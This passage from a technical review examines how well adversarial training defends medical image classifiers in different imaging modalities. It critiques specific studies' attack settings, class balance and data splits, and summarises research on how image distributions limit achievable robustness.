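A larger problem for the distribution explanation is that, on the same MRI scans, training on FGSM copies recovered 64% of the lost accuracy and training on PGD copies recovered 6%. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, so the FGSM copies were at least as far from the clean scans, pixel by pixel, as the PGD copies, yet the network still learned from them. PGD did less damage than FGSM to the undefended MRI network, which suggests that it didn't shift the network's internal features more. If it did, and if distance in those features is what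 matters, the explanation could still hold. Mixing clean and attacked images in batch normalisation can't account for the difference either, because these networks have no batch normalisation layers.

Abd El-Aziz and colleagues give differences in "biological texture" and the high contrast of the brain scans as a separate reason why the attacks hurt some modalities more than others. They did not measure texture or contrast either. Shrinking a brain slice to 64 by 64 pixels removes much of its fine texture, so it is hard to know how much of the original difference remained in the images given to the networks.

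### The RDMAA defence

This study used adversarial training only as a comparison method. Abd El-Aziz and colleagues propose a different defence, RDMAA (Robust Defense Model against Adversarial Attacks), which starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The compressing half, the encoder, has the same convolutional and pooling layers as the classifier. They trained a separate autoencoder for each modality on clean and attacked images to rebuild the clean version. They then copied the encoder's weights into the classifier, gave its remaining layers random weights and trained it to diagnose. The idea is that an encoder trained to undo the attack already extracts features that the attack barely changes.

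| Dataset | Clean | Under PGD | Under FGSM | Recovery share, PGD | Recovery share, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 91% | 83% | 88% | 86% | 96% |
| Leukaemia | 90% | 87% | 89% | 102% | 115% |
| MRI | 96% | 93% | 93% | 89% | 92% |

The shares above 100% are possible because RDMAA also raised the leukaemia network's clean accuracy, from 86% to 90%. With RDMAA, the MRI network recovered 89% of the accuracy it lost under PGD, compared with 6% after adversarial training. If these figures are right, a defence can work on these MRI images, and the poor result came from how this study did adversarial training.

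However, the comparison between the two defences is uneven. The autoencoder was trained on clean, FGSM and PGD images together, while adversarial training exposed each network to only one kind of attack. Abd El-Aziz and colleagues also do not specify whether the classifier's final training used attacked images. The results for both defences depend on which network the attacks targeted.

### Attacks aimed at another network

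Abd El-Aziz and colleagues say they made the adversarial images from the gradients of the "previously trained" diagnostic networks. They list one set of adversarial test images per modality, equal in number to the clean test images, and describe no attack on a defended network. They therefore probably tested both defences on images made to fool the original, undefended networks. If so, the attacks they call white-box were white-box only for those original networks.

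Attacking the cancer networks with their own gradients could change the results a great deal. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' defended model fell sharply when the attack used that model's own gradients. The attacks on the cancer networks are weaker, so the drop might be smaller, but the study doesn't rule out a large one.

A simple control would be to train a second undefended network from a new random start and test it on the stored adversarial images. It might do quite well just because its weak points differ from those of the first network. If it scored 75% on the attacked lung images, for example, most of the 40-point gain credited to adversarial training would come from using a different network.

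Stored attacks could also produce the gap between modalities. Curl and colleagues found that attacked images fool other networks more often in some modalities than in others. If adversarial lung images transfer poorly between networks and adversarial MRI scans transfer well, every new lung network will appear to have recovered and no new MRI network will. RDMAA's 93% on attacked MRI scans is evidence against this, since those scans did not fool it. But RDMAA started from different weights, so it may be less similar to the original network than the adversarially trained networks are.

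The PGD attack was probably faulty. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM does at the same budget, but the undefended lung network had 40% accuracy under PGD and 35% under FGSM, and the MRI network had 77% under PGD and 70% under FGSM. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes this pattern as a frequent sign of an incorrect iterative attack, and recommends plotting the loss at each iteration and trying a smaller step size if the attack is not making steady progress.

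The step size is a likely cause. Abd El-Aziz and colleagues give it as 0.002 in the text and 0.02 in the results tables, and with only three steps either value causes trouble at a budget of 0.005:

- With steps of 0.002, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all three steps go the same way. If one of them goes the other way, the pixel ends just 0.002 from its original value, while FGSM would have moved it by 0.005.
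- With steps of 0.02, each step is four times the budget, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient lands on one edge of its permitted range. The first step is identical to FGSM, and the next two can throw pixels to the opposite edge and undo the damage.

The attacks passed another basic check, since accuracy fell as the budget grew. But the study's lowest recovery share, 6% for MRI, comes from a PGD attack that was weaker than a single-step attack on the same scans, so it is weak evidence of how well adversarial training would work against a working version of PGD.

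Abd El-Aziz and colleagues give the undefended network's accuracy on leukaemia under PGD as 36% in the abstract and one table, but as 47% in another table. The higher figure is more likely because they report that RDMAA raised accuracy by 40 points, to 87%. If it is correct, adversarial training gained 21 points instead of 32, and the recovery share falls from 64% to 54%. The leukaemia gains would then nearly fit the stated range of 10 to 20 points, though the MRI gains still would not.

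### The lung images are CT, and most show no nodule

The lung images come from LUNA16, a public collection of 888 CT scans assembled for a nodule detection competition. Abd El-Aziz and colleagues call the images X-rays throughout, perhaps because CT scanners use X-rays, but their study compares CT, microscopy and MRI. Citing it as evidence that adversarial training works especially well on X-rays repeats a labelling error.

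The class balance in this set matters even more. For *A novel benign and malignant classification model for lung nodules*, Lv, Kang and colleagues (2024) prepared a subset of the same collection with 6,484 training and 1,622 test images, in which one image in six shows a nodule. The cancer study used the same numbers of images, with the 6,484 covering both training and validation, so it very probably used the same subset. If so, a program that always answers "no nodule" is right about 83% of the time.

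The study's figures support the one-in-six ratio. Under PGD, the undefended lung network had an accuracy of 40% and a recall of 49%. If that recall is an average over the two classes, it would have equalled the accuracy in a balanced test set. A one-in-six ratio would mean that the network recognised about 63% of the nodules and 36% of the other images. Those rates would give an average precision of 49% and an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 38%, close to the reported 50% and 38%.

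The adversarially trained lung network scored 80% under PGD, less than the program that never finds a nodule. That program's recovery share would also be higher, at 87% compared with the network's 80%. Always giving the same answer would work less well on the other two sets. "Early" is right on about 30% of the leukaemia images and "glioma" on about 47% of the MRI slices, both below what the undefended networks scored under attack. So the lung set's lead may come partly from its class balance. If adversarial training made the network favour the more common answer, its accuracy under attack would rise without any improvement in finding nodules. RDMAA did not work this way, since its reported recall under PGD implies that it still found roughly 73% of the nodules. Abd El-Aziz and colleagues tabulate only accuracy for the adversarially trained network, so it can't be checked in the same way.

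### The MRI result

With 307 test images, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 78% is about 4.6 points either way, and a gain of one point corresponds to about three scans. If the accuracies before and after training are treated as independent, the interval for the gain runs from about −6 to 8 points. The attack lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the recovery share is between about −31% and 42%. Even the top of this range is well below the lung network's 80%, so the small test set does not by itself explain the gap. Comparing the two networks scan by scan would give a narrower range, but the study does not report results for individual scans. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs, since the study gives only one figure for each network.

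The random split is another concern. The MRI set has about 13 slices per patient, so nearly every patient in the test set must also have slices in the training set. Badža and Barjaktarović (2020), in *Classification of Brain Tumors from MRI Images Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, measured the effect of this overlap. According to the survey *Deep Learning in Selected Cancers' Image Analysis*, they used 3,064 brain scans from Nanfang Hospital in China, which also supplied the scans in the cancer study. Their network reached 95.40% accuracy when they split the data by image and 84.45% when they kept each patient's images together. The cancer study's clean accuracy is also about 95%, so its network might well score about ten points lower on new patients. Its attacked and defended accuracies under a split by patient are unknown. The leukaemia set, with about 37 images per patient, has the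 same weakness, and so does the lung set, because LUNA16 can list several locations for one nodule.

An earlier study ranked the modalities in the opposite order. In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) studied lung nodules on CT, breast lesions on mammograms and brain metastases on MRI. Their lung images came from the larger database from which the LUNA16 organisers selected their scans, and they correctly labelled them as CT. They used a much larger network, already trained on everyday photographs, balanced the two classes in each dataset and filled half of every training batch with PGD images. At a budget of 0.002, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD attack from 24.3% to 87.2% on MRI, from 26.9% to 67.7% on CT and from 27.7% to 63.4% on mammograms.

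The brain MRI networks gained the most in one study and the least in the other. The tasks differed, since Joel and colleagues asked only whether a lesion was cancerous and Abd El-Aziz and colleagues asked which of three tumours a scan showed. But if something about the distribution of MRI images made adversarial training ineffective, it should have limited the gains in both studies.

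## The same training recipe repeated in different modalities

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in every modality in the table below, but the gains varied widely and the ranking of the modalities differed between studies. Most of the figures are several years old. The earliest come from Joel and colleagues and from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021), followed by Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), Dong and colleagues (2024) and Mouton and colleagues (2026).

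Each arrow runs from the undefended model to the adversarially trained one, and a dash marks a figure the study does not tabulate. Rodriguez and colleagues tabulate their undefended networks only at smaller budgets, so the table has no starting figures for them under attack. But they report that adversarial training added more than 60 points on X-rays, 73 on skin images and 46 on OCT at the budgets shown.

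| Study | Network | Attack and budget | Images (classes) | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | WRN-16-8 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Colon tissue, microscopy (9) | 88.6 → 76.1 | 0 → 57.5 |
| | | | OCT (4) | 82.9 → 72.6 | 0 → 59.0 |
| | | | Abdominal CT (11) | – → 73.7 | 0 → 67.9 |
| | | | Chest X-ray (2) | – → 83.7 | 0 → 73.9 |
| | | | Breast ultrasound (2) | – → 74.8 | 0 → 64.8 |
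| Dong and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Fundus (2) | 71.3 → 58.8 | 0 → 52.3 |
| | | | Fundus (4) | 50.0 → 46.7 | 0 → 35.0 |
| | | | Skin (2) | 64.9 → 61.2 | 8.4 → 48.4 |
| | | | Skin (3) | 60.0 → 52.0 | 0.8 → 35.5 |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | ResNet-8 | PGD, 10/255 | Chest X-ray (2) | 97.4 → 94.0 | – → 82.1 |
| | | PGD, 1/255 | Skin (2) | 95.5 → 88.1 | – → 82.4 |
| | | PGD, 4/255 | OCT (4) | 95.5 → 78.1 | – → 47.3 |
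| | ResNet-50 | PGD, 10/255 | Chest X-ray (2) | 96.9 → 89.9 | – → 61.1 |
| | | PGD, 1/255 | Skin (2) | 95.2 → 89.6 | – → 74.9 |
| | | PGD, 4/255 | OCT (4) | 95.2 → 88.7 | – → 68.0 |
| Joel and colleagues | VGG16 | PGD, 0.002 | Lung CT (2) | 75.4 → – | 26.9 → 67.7 |
| | | | Mammogram (2) | 76.4 → – | 27.7 → 63.4 |
| | | | Brain MRI (2) | 93.6 → – | 24.3 → 87.2 |
| *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* | A different one each time | PGD, 4/255 | Skin (2) | 87.5 → – | 0 → 80.2 |
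| | | | Fundus (several) | 89.0 → – | 0 → 25.0 |
| | | | Chest X-ray (multi-label) | 86.5 → – | 45.0 → 81.6 |

### Why MRI looked both most and least fragile

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites accuracies of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI for Joel and colleagues' undefended models under PGD attacks at 0.004. MRI looks the most fragile in these results, but in Abd El-Aziz and colleagues' cancer study, the MRI network lost the fewest points to PGD.

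The contradiction comes from how the attack treats images the model already misclassifies. Joel and colleagues' models were wrong on 24.6% of clean CT images, 23.6% of mammograms and 6.4% of MRI scans, and these error rates almost exactly match the accuracies under attack. The attack had evidently reversed nearly every prediction, including the wrong ones, which became correct. In a two-class task, this happens when an attack pushes an image away from the model's own prediction instead of its true label. The software they used, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, does this by default. When such an attack reverses every prediction, the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

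Smaller budgets are more informative. If the clean accuracy is $c$ and the attack reverses a share $r$ of predictions, right and wrong alike, the accuracy under attack is

$$A = c(1-r) + (1-c)\,r$$

At a budget of 0.001, accuracy was 41.8% on CT, 45.4% on mammograms and 61.4% on MRI. The attack had therefore reversed about 66% of the CT predictions, 59% of the mammogram predictions and 37% of the MRI predictions. These are rough estimates, because wrong predictions probably reverse more easily than right ones. Joel and colleagues also identified the fifth of each test set that was easiest to attack. Predictions on those images changed at budgets below 0.0003 on CT, 0.00025 on mammograms and 0.0006 on MRI. The MRI budget was about twice the other two, so both studies found MRI the hardest modality to attack with PGD.

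With adversarial training, Joel and colleagues' MRI model recovered 91% of the accuracy it had lost to PGD, compared with 6% in Abd El-Aziz and colleagues' cancer study. Joel and colleagues made new PGD images for every training batch, while Abd El-Aziz and colleagues apparently reused a fixed set and probably had a faulty PGD attack.

Joel and colleagues' own ranking may also depend on their settings. The recovery shares were 91% for MRI, 84% for CT and 73% for mammograms, and the training budgets fell in the same order, at 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002. All three models then faced attacks of 0.002, so the MRI model had trained against attacks twice as large as those in the test. The mammogram model also trained for half as many passes through its data, on images with about a quarter of the area. Under FGSM the order changed slightly, with 89% for CT, 87% for MRI and 74% for mammograms. (Their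 text gives larger gains for CT and MRI than their table does. The shares here use the table.)

### One network in five modalities

Mouton and colleagues came closest to a like-for-like comparison. They trained the same 16-layer network from random weights on five MedMNIST datasets, all at 32 by 32 pixels. The recipe was TRADES with $\beta = 5$, ten-step PGD and a perturbation budget of 4/255. For each dataset, they tried 12 to 32 combinations of settings and chose the one that performed best on separate validation images. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every undefended network to about 0%, so no modality was more robust than the others before adversarial training.

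The defended networks kept between 76% and 92% of their own clean accuracy, with microscopy lowest and CT highest. But the datasets have between two and eleven classes, and guessing scores much higher with two. Mouton and colleagues report balanced accuracy, on which a constant answer scores 1 divided by the number of classes, so it is easy to subtract that score from both figures:

$$\text{above-chance share} = \frac{A_{\text{attacked}} - 1/k}{A_{\text{clean}} - 1/k}$$

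Here $k$ is the number of classes, and both accuracies belong to the defended network.

| Images | Score from guessing | Share of clean accuracy kept | Above-chance share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | 9% | 92% | 91% |
| Chest X-ray | 50% | 88% | 71% |
| Breast ultrasound | 50% | 87% | 60% |
| OCT | 25% | 81% | 71% |
| Colon tissue, microscopy | 11% | 76% | 71% |

Three modalities now tie at 71%. Ultrasound is lower, but its test set has only 156 images, so its accuracy under attack is uncertain by roughly 8 points, more than half of the 15 points it kept above chance. AutoAttack may also have been too weak on the two-class X-ray and ultrasound sets, because one of its attacks needs more classes.

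Only CT has a clear lead, and the amount of data can't explain it, since the CT set has about 25,000 images while the microscopy and OCT sets each have more than 100,000. The task is a more likely reason. The CT network classified organs, whose outlines survive both shrinking to 32 pixels and a small change to each pixel. The colon tissue types in the microscopy set differ more in fine texture. MedMNIST also takes its colon test images from a different clinical centre than its training images, which makes that test harder for reasons unrelated to microscopy.

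### Retina, skin and chest X-rays in one benchmark

Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on fundus and skin images with the same training budget of 8/255. Which modality looked more robust depended on the size of the attack. With the full set of classes, the skin model was slightly ahead under AutoAttack at 1/255 (47.9% against 45.8%), but the fundus model was ahead at 8/255 (28.3% against 20.9%). The order reversed in the same way for the two-class models.

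The drop in clean accuracy also varied. With two classes, the fundus model lost 12.5 points and the skin model 3.7, while with the full set of classes they lost 3.3 and 8.0. None of these models was very accurate to begin with, and the fundus set has only 1,200 images. One defended two-class fundus model, trained with a method called MART, was right on 55.0% of clean images and 54.6% under AutoAttack at 2/255, so it lost little accuracy under attack but was barely better than random guessing.

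For chest X-rays, Dong and colleagues took 10,000 images from a collection labelled with 14 diseases and measured AUC. With adversarial training, AUC on clean images rose from 0.710 to 0.714, and to 0.736 when they halved the training budget. The model trained at the smaller budget was slightly less robust at every attack size. They suggest that chest X-rays have such similar backgrounds and anatomy that small perturbations work as useful extra training data. They did not test this explanation, and clean AUC did not rise with every method and budget they tried.

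They also tested segmentation, in which a network outlines a region instead of naming a disease. One network outlined skin lesions and another outlined lungs on chest X-rays. Both were U-Nets trained on 2,000 images, so they are the benchmark's best-matched pair in amount of data. They were scored with the Dice coefficient, where 1 is a perfect outline. It is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas.

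| | Clean | PGD at 8/255, undefended | PGD at 8/255, adversarially trained | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.883 → 0.867 | 0.140 | 0.694 | 75% |
| Lungs on X-ray | 0.988 → 0.981 | 0.246 | 0.860 | 83% |

The lung network had the higher recovery share at every budget from 1/255 to 8/255, and both networks lost less than 0.02 on clean images. However, lungs appear in nearly the same place on every X-ray, while skin lesions vary in size, shape and position. A network that had learned only where lungs usually are could outline them fairly well without relying on the pixels the attack changed.

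### The number of classes and their balance

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of classes while keeping the images and the network the same. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the defended fundus model kept 74% of its clean accuracy with two classes and 64% with four. The skin model kept 57% with two classes and 43% with three. Part of the drop occurs because random guessing is less accurate when there are more classes. The rest is probably because the attacker has more wrong classes to push an image towards, and the image may lie close to one of them.

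Uneven class sizes can distort the results even more. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, the adversarially trained skin network had 80.2% accuracy under attack. Most of the accuracies listed for skin networks are multiples of 1/379, so the test set is probably the one from ISIC 2016, a public skin image competition. In that set, 304 of the 379 images are benign, so a network that called every image benign would also score 80.2%.

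The other two results have similar problems. The fundus network scored 25.0%, the same as random guessing among the dataset's four disease grades. The X-ray network scored 81.6% on a task with 14 possible diseases, most of which are absent from most images. If the score counts each disease separately, a network that never found any disease would also score well. The large gap between fundus images and the other two modalities may therefore come entirely from how the classes are set up.

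Dong and colleagues' results support this. They used the same fundus collection and attack budget (4/255), but with one network for both modalities. Results on fundus images were 4 points higher than on skin images in the two-class task and half a point lower with the full set of classes.

### The choice of network

Changing a network's depth can reverse which of two modalities it classifies more accurately. Rodriguez and colleagues trained ResNets of different depths in each of their three modalities. With 8 layers, the defended network's accuracy was 82.1% on X-rays and 47.3% on OCT. With 50 layers, it was 61.1% on X-rays and 68.0% on OCT. The attack budget differed between the modalities but not between the networks, so the extra layers account for the change of about 21 points in each modality.

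Rodriguez and colleagues attacked about 150 images per class, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time for X-rays and 25% for OCT. The 50-layer X-ray network was only 11 percentage points better than guessing. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network with the highest clean accuracy after training is usually the most robust. This fits the OCT results, where the more robust 50-layer network was also more accurate on clean images. The OCT set has 84,495 images in four classes, so it may need a larger network than the X-ray set, which has 5,863 images in two classes.

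In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, larger networks were usually more robust. On fundus images with four classes, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 24.2% for MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, and 41.5% for the much larger Wide-ResNet-28-10. On skin images, it rose from 23.2% to 31.8%, so the gap between the two modalities grew from 1 point with the small network to almost 10 with the large one. But with the HAT recipe, ResNet-18 scored only 1.7% on fundus images, while the smaller MobileNetV2 scored 27.5%.

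The choice of network matters just as much without a defence. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* attacked six undefended networks on the same skin images with the same four-step PGD. All six had between 82% and 88% accuracy on clean images, but under attack their accuracy ranged from 0% for a network with attention modules, which highlight parts of the image, to 52.8% for VGG19, an older and simpler design. A study that used VGG19 for skin images and an attention network for another modality would probably find skin images more robust, regardless of the images themselves.

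### Microscopy and vision transformers

Recent microscopy studies provide more evidence about fragility than about adversarial training. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) tested networks that detect malaria parasites in blood smears. One was a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. After it was compressed for portable devices, its accuracy on clean images was 97.9%. White-box PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of both this network and a small convolutional one to 0%. The transformer was still 81% accurate under attacks made against another network.

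*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) attacked four small networks, each trained from random weights on blood cells and on colon tissue. Their scores under PGD, averaged over several attack budgets, were between 0.08 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each network's scores on the two kinds of microscopy differed by at most 0.023. The best and worst networks differed by 0.048 on blood cells and 0.060 on colon tissue, so here too the choice of network affected scores more than the type of image did.

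Neither study measured what adversarial training would add. *Evaluating and enhancing the robustness of vision transformers against adversarial attacks* (2024) explores adversarial training for transformers in medical imaging, and notes that earlier work had not thoroughly tested transformers in this field. The best evidence on training with microscopy images therefore comes from the leukaemia images in the cancer study and from Mouton and colleagues' colon tissue images, where results were about as good as for OCT and X-rays after subtracting chance.

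### Training budget, image size and amount of data

Whether adversarial training helps can depend on the details of the recipe. Joel and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hirano and colleagues in which it generally did not improve robustness on skin images, OCT or chest X-rays. Joel and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the training procedure, such as whether it uses one-step or repeated attacks. They also found that training with perturbations that were too small gave little protection, while perturbations that were too large stopped the model from learning.

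Small training attacks may explain a weak result on mammograms. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that plain adversarial training was no more than 5 points better than ordinary training at most attack sizes. They suggest that the images' high resolution (1,024 by 1,024 pixels) makes them hard to attack. But they trained with an attack size of 0.15, and the undefended network stayed above 50% up to a size of about 5, so the training attacks were probably too small to teach the network much.

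Joel and colleagues' comparison with non-medical images suggests that higher resolution makes attacks easier. PGD attacks with a perturbation size of 0.002 lowered their medical models' performance by 48 to 69 points and a CIFAR-10 model's by only 4. They concluded that medical images are more vulnerable, but their CT and MRI inputs had 49 times as many pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear argument to show that small changes to more pixels can add up to a larger effect.

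The two findings can both be true if the studies measured budgets differently. Joel and colleagues capped how much each pixel could change. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues don't specify their measure, but mention the L2 norm as a common choice. An L2 norm of 5 spread evenly over a mammogram of that size changes each pixel by about 0.005, compared with about 0.022 over one of their 225-by-225 X-rays.

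The effect of dataset size is also hard to isolate. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) trained models on lung CT, knee MRI and chest X-rays. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy when data were limited, and the loss was smaller with enough data. But in comparisons between datasets, the larger ones often lose more accuracy. Mouton and colleagues' networks lost between 2 and 12 points of clean accuracy, including 12 on colon tissue and 10 on OCT, the two largest datasets.

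In Rodriguez and colleagues' study, three of the four networks again lost the most clean accuracy on the largest dataset, OCT. Clean accuracy fell by 3 to 12 points on X-rays, 5 to 7 on skin images and 6 to 32 on OCT. But the OCT networks also had the largest training budget, and larger training budgets usually reduce clean accuracy more. The OCT losses are also uncertain because the paper lists the same clean accuracies, to two decimal places, for the undefended OCT and skin networks, which is probably a copying error.

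### Does any ranking of modalities hold?

The ranking of modalities differs between these studies. MRI did better than CT in Joel and colleagues' study but worse in the cancer study. Fundus images did far worse than skin images when the networks and numbers of classes differed, but about equally well when these matched. CT did best in Mouton and colleagues' study, where the task was to recognise organs, but not in Joel and colleagues' main test, where the task was to tell whether a lung nodule was cancerous.

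X-rays and OCT can be compared more closely because Mouton et al. and Rodriguez et al. used images from the same published collection. Mouton et al.'s two networks kept the same share of their above-chance accuracy. In Rodriguez et al.'s study, X-rays did much better than OCT with the 8-layer network and slightly worse with the 50-layer one. The attack on the X-rays was also two and a half times as large, so the 50-layer result might change if the attacks were the same size.

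Factors other than modality are large enough to produce most of the reported gaps. On the same images, changing the number of classes caused a 9 to 14 point change in the share of clean accuracy kept. Changing the network altered accuracy under attack by 17 points on fundus images and 21 on X-rays and OCT. With the network and budget fixed, the gap between fundus and skin images was 0 to 10 points for the standard recipe. Modality could still have a real effect, but it would be hard to detect among differences this large.

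Martínez-Martínez and colleagues matched the diagnostic task most closely across modalities, using ResNet-18 to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs on both X-rays and ultrasound, at similar image sizes. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on ultrasound but not on X-rays. In both modalities it was more robust at larger budgets than their combined method, although they rank the combined method first in their abstract. But the training budget was 2 for X-rays and 0.3 for ultrasound. The 3,119 ultrasound frames also came from only 195 videos, so frames from one video may be in both the training and test sets.

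## How the distribution of the images limits the robustness that training can reach

Comparisons between medical datasets can't isolate the effect of the images, because too much else changes along with the modality. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) ran a cleaner test on small non-medical images, changing only how the images looked and keeping the task and labels fixed. They trained and tested each model on the same version of the data, so no robustness had to carry over between versions. Clean accuracy after ordinary training hardly changed between most versions, but robust accuracy after adversarial training varied by tens of percentage points.

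The best clean accuracies on two standard datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, are less than 3 percentage points apart. But the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues gave 89.3% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, even though the MNIST attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255.

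### Two tasks with the same clean error

Ding and colleagues use an invented example to show how two equally easy tasks can differ in robustness. Each image has $d$ pixels, and each pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the first task, the label is 1 if the first pixel is brighter than ½ and 0 otherwise. A classifier that applies this rule is never wrong on clean images. An attack can change its prediction only if the first pixel is within $\varepsilon$ of ½, which is the case for a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the images.

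An invertible map can turn every image with a bright first pixel into one whose average brightness is above ½, and every other image into one whose average is ½ or below. A classifier can undo the map, so the best clean error is still zero. But the attacker can now shift the average by $\varepsilon$ by shifting every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction. The average of thousands of random pixels is nearly always very close to ½, so this is enough to change the answer for almost every image.

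The variance of the average is at most $1/(4d)$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the average lies more than $\varepsilon$ from ½ is at most $1/(4d\varepsilon^2)$, and the attack works on all the other images:

$$\text{robust error} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the robust error is about 6% in the first task and at least 92% in the second. The true error in the second task is close to 100%, because $\varepsilon$ is six times the standard deviation of the average, which is about 0.005.

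These errors are for the classifier that is perfect on clean images. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have a robust error of only 50% in the second task, because no attack can change its output. The second task therefore involves a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that hardly arises in the first.

Two tasks can have identical pixel statistics, for example when the images in both are spread evenly over the space of possible images, and still differ in how the label depends on the pixels. In one task the label may depend on a single pixel, and in the other it may depend slightly on all of them. Comparing pixel histograms would not show this difference, so a study that attributes a gap between modalities to their "distribution" has to consider the labels as well as the images.

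How robust a classifier can become depends partly on how the images are distributed. A theorem about high-dimensional geometry shows that if images fill the space evenly and belong to ten equally common classes, an attack with an L2 norm of 0.5 can fool any perfectly accurate classifier on at least 94% of them. Real images don't fill the space evenly, and classifiers can be robust on some of them. Ding and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 and used a training method that gives a provable upper limit on the error under any permitted attack. That limit was 3.0% on the rounded digits and 37.7% on the originals.

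### Changing the images and keeping the task

The rounding experiment suggested that nearly black-and-white images are easier to defend. To test this, Ding and colleagues made MNIST images greyer and CIFAR-10 images more extreme. For MNIST, they replaced each pixel with the average of a small square around it wherever that average was brighter, which gives the digits soft grey edges. For CIFAR-10, they used a saturation formula:

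$$\hat{x} = \operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12$$

A level of $p = 2$ leaves the image unchanged. Higher levels push each pixel towards 0 or 1, and an infinite level rounds it to one of the two. Lower levels pull each pixel towards mid-grey. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The attack is PGD, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
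|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original (saturation 2) | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
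| CIFAR-10, rounded | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

Saturation at level 8 lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by less than 2 points but raised the defended network's accuracy under attack by 35 points. The attack changed only about 6% of the defended network's predictions, so most of its remaining errors were on images it also misclassified without the attack. Full rounding removed real information from the photographs, and ordinary accuracy fell to 80%.

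Part of the gain probably arises because the transformation changes which attacks the budget allows, even though a person would still recognise the picture. For example, a pixel of 0.51, just brighter than mid-grey, becomes 0.571 at saturation level 4. Lowering the new value by 8/255 has the same effect as lowering the original pixel by 0.007, less than a quarter of what the same budget allows on the original image. Near black and white, the same budget allows a larger change than it did before the transformation.

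Milder changes to the images also affected adversarial training. Ding and colleagues applied gamma correction, a routine exposure adjustment that replaces each pixel value $x$ with $x^\gamma$, to CIFAR-10. They used values of $\gamma$ from 0.6 (brighter) to 1.4 (darker), which change a mid-grey pixel of 0.50 to 0.66 and 0.38 respectively. With ordinary training, clean accuracy stayed almost the same across these values, but with adversarial training, both clean and robust accuracy varied widely. They concluded that a robustness benchmark may not predict results on images taken with different lighting or camera settings, even if the images show the same things.

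Images that are harder to classify can be easier to defend against attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, an ordinary network was 92.7% accurate, while an adversarially trained one scored 81.2% on clean images and 65.3% under attack. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to black-and-white outlines, ordinary accuracy fell to 88.3%, because outlines contain less information. But the adversarially trained network scored 87.2% on clean outlines and 86.6% under attack.

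### Explanations that did not hold up

Ding and colleagues tested whether saturation has its effect because a pixel already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, and they rejected this explanation. The restriction does make the volume of permitted perturbations smaller for rounded CIFAR-10 images than for the originals, by a factor of about $2^{2988}$. But when they let the attack push pixels below 0 and above 1, accuracy under attack fell only from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original images and from 79.7% to 79.4% on the rounded ones.

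The distance between classes explained robust accuracy better. Saturation moves images of different classes further apart, and robust accuracy generally rose with this distance. But distance can't account for the spread of about 9 points among three versions of MNIST rescaled to have the same distance between classes, where robust accuracy was 89.6% on smoothed digits, 94.9% on original digits and 98.5% on rounded ones.

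Larger networks helped only up to a point. On MNIST, robust accuracy rose from 87.1% for a network with an eighth of the standard width to 95.1% at the standard width, but widening the network further did not raise it. On CIFAR-10, making the network four times as wide raised robust accuracy on the training images from 50.4% to 90.3% but lowered it on the test images from 45.5% to 43.2%. Adding training images kept raising robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images up to the full dataset. Ding and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation for why robustness is sensitive to the distribution of the images.

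### Why robust training needs more images

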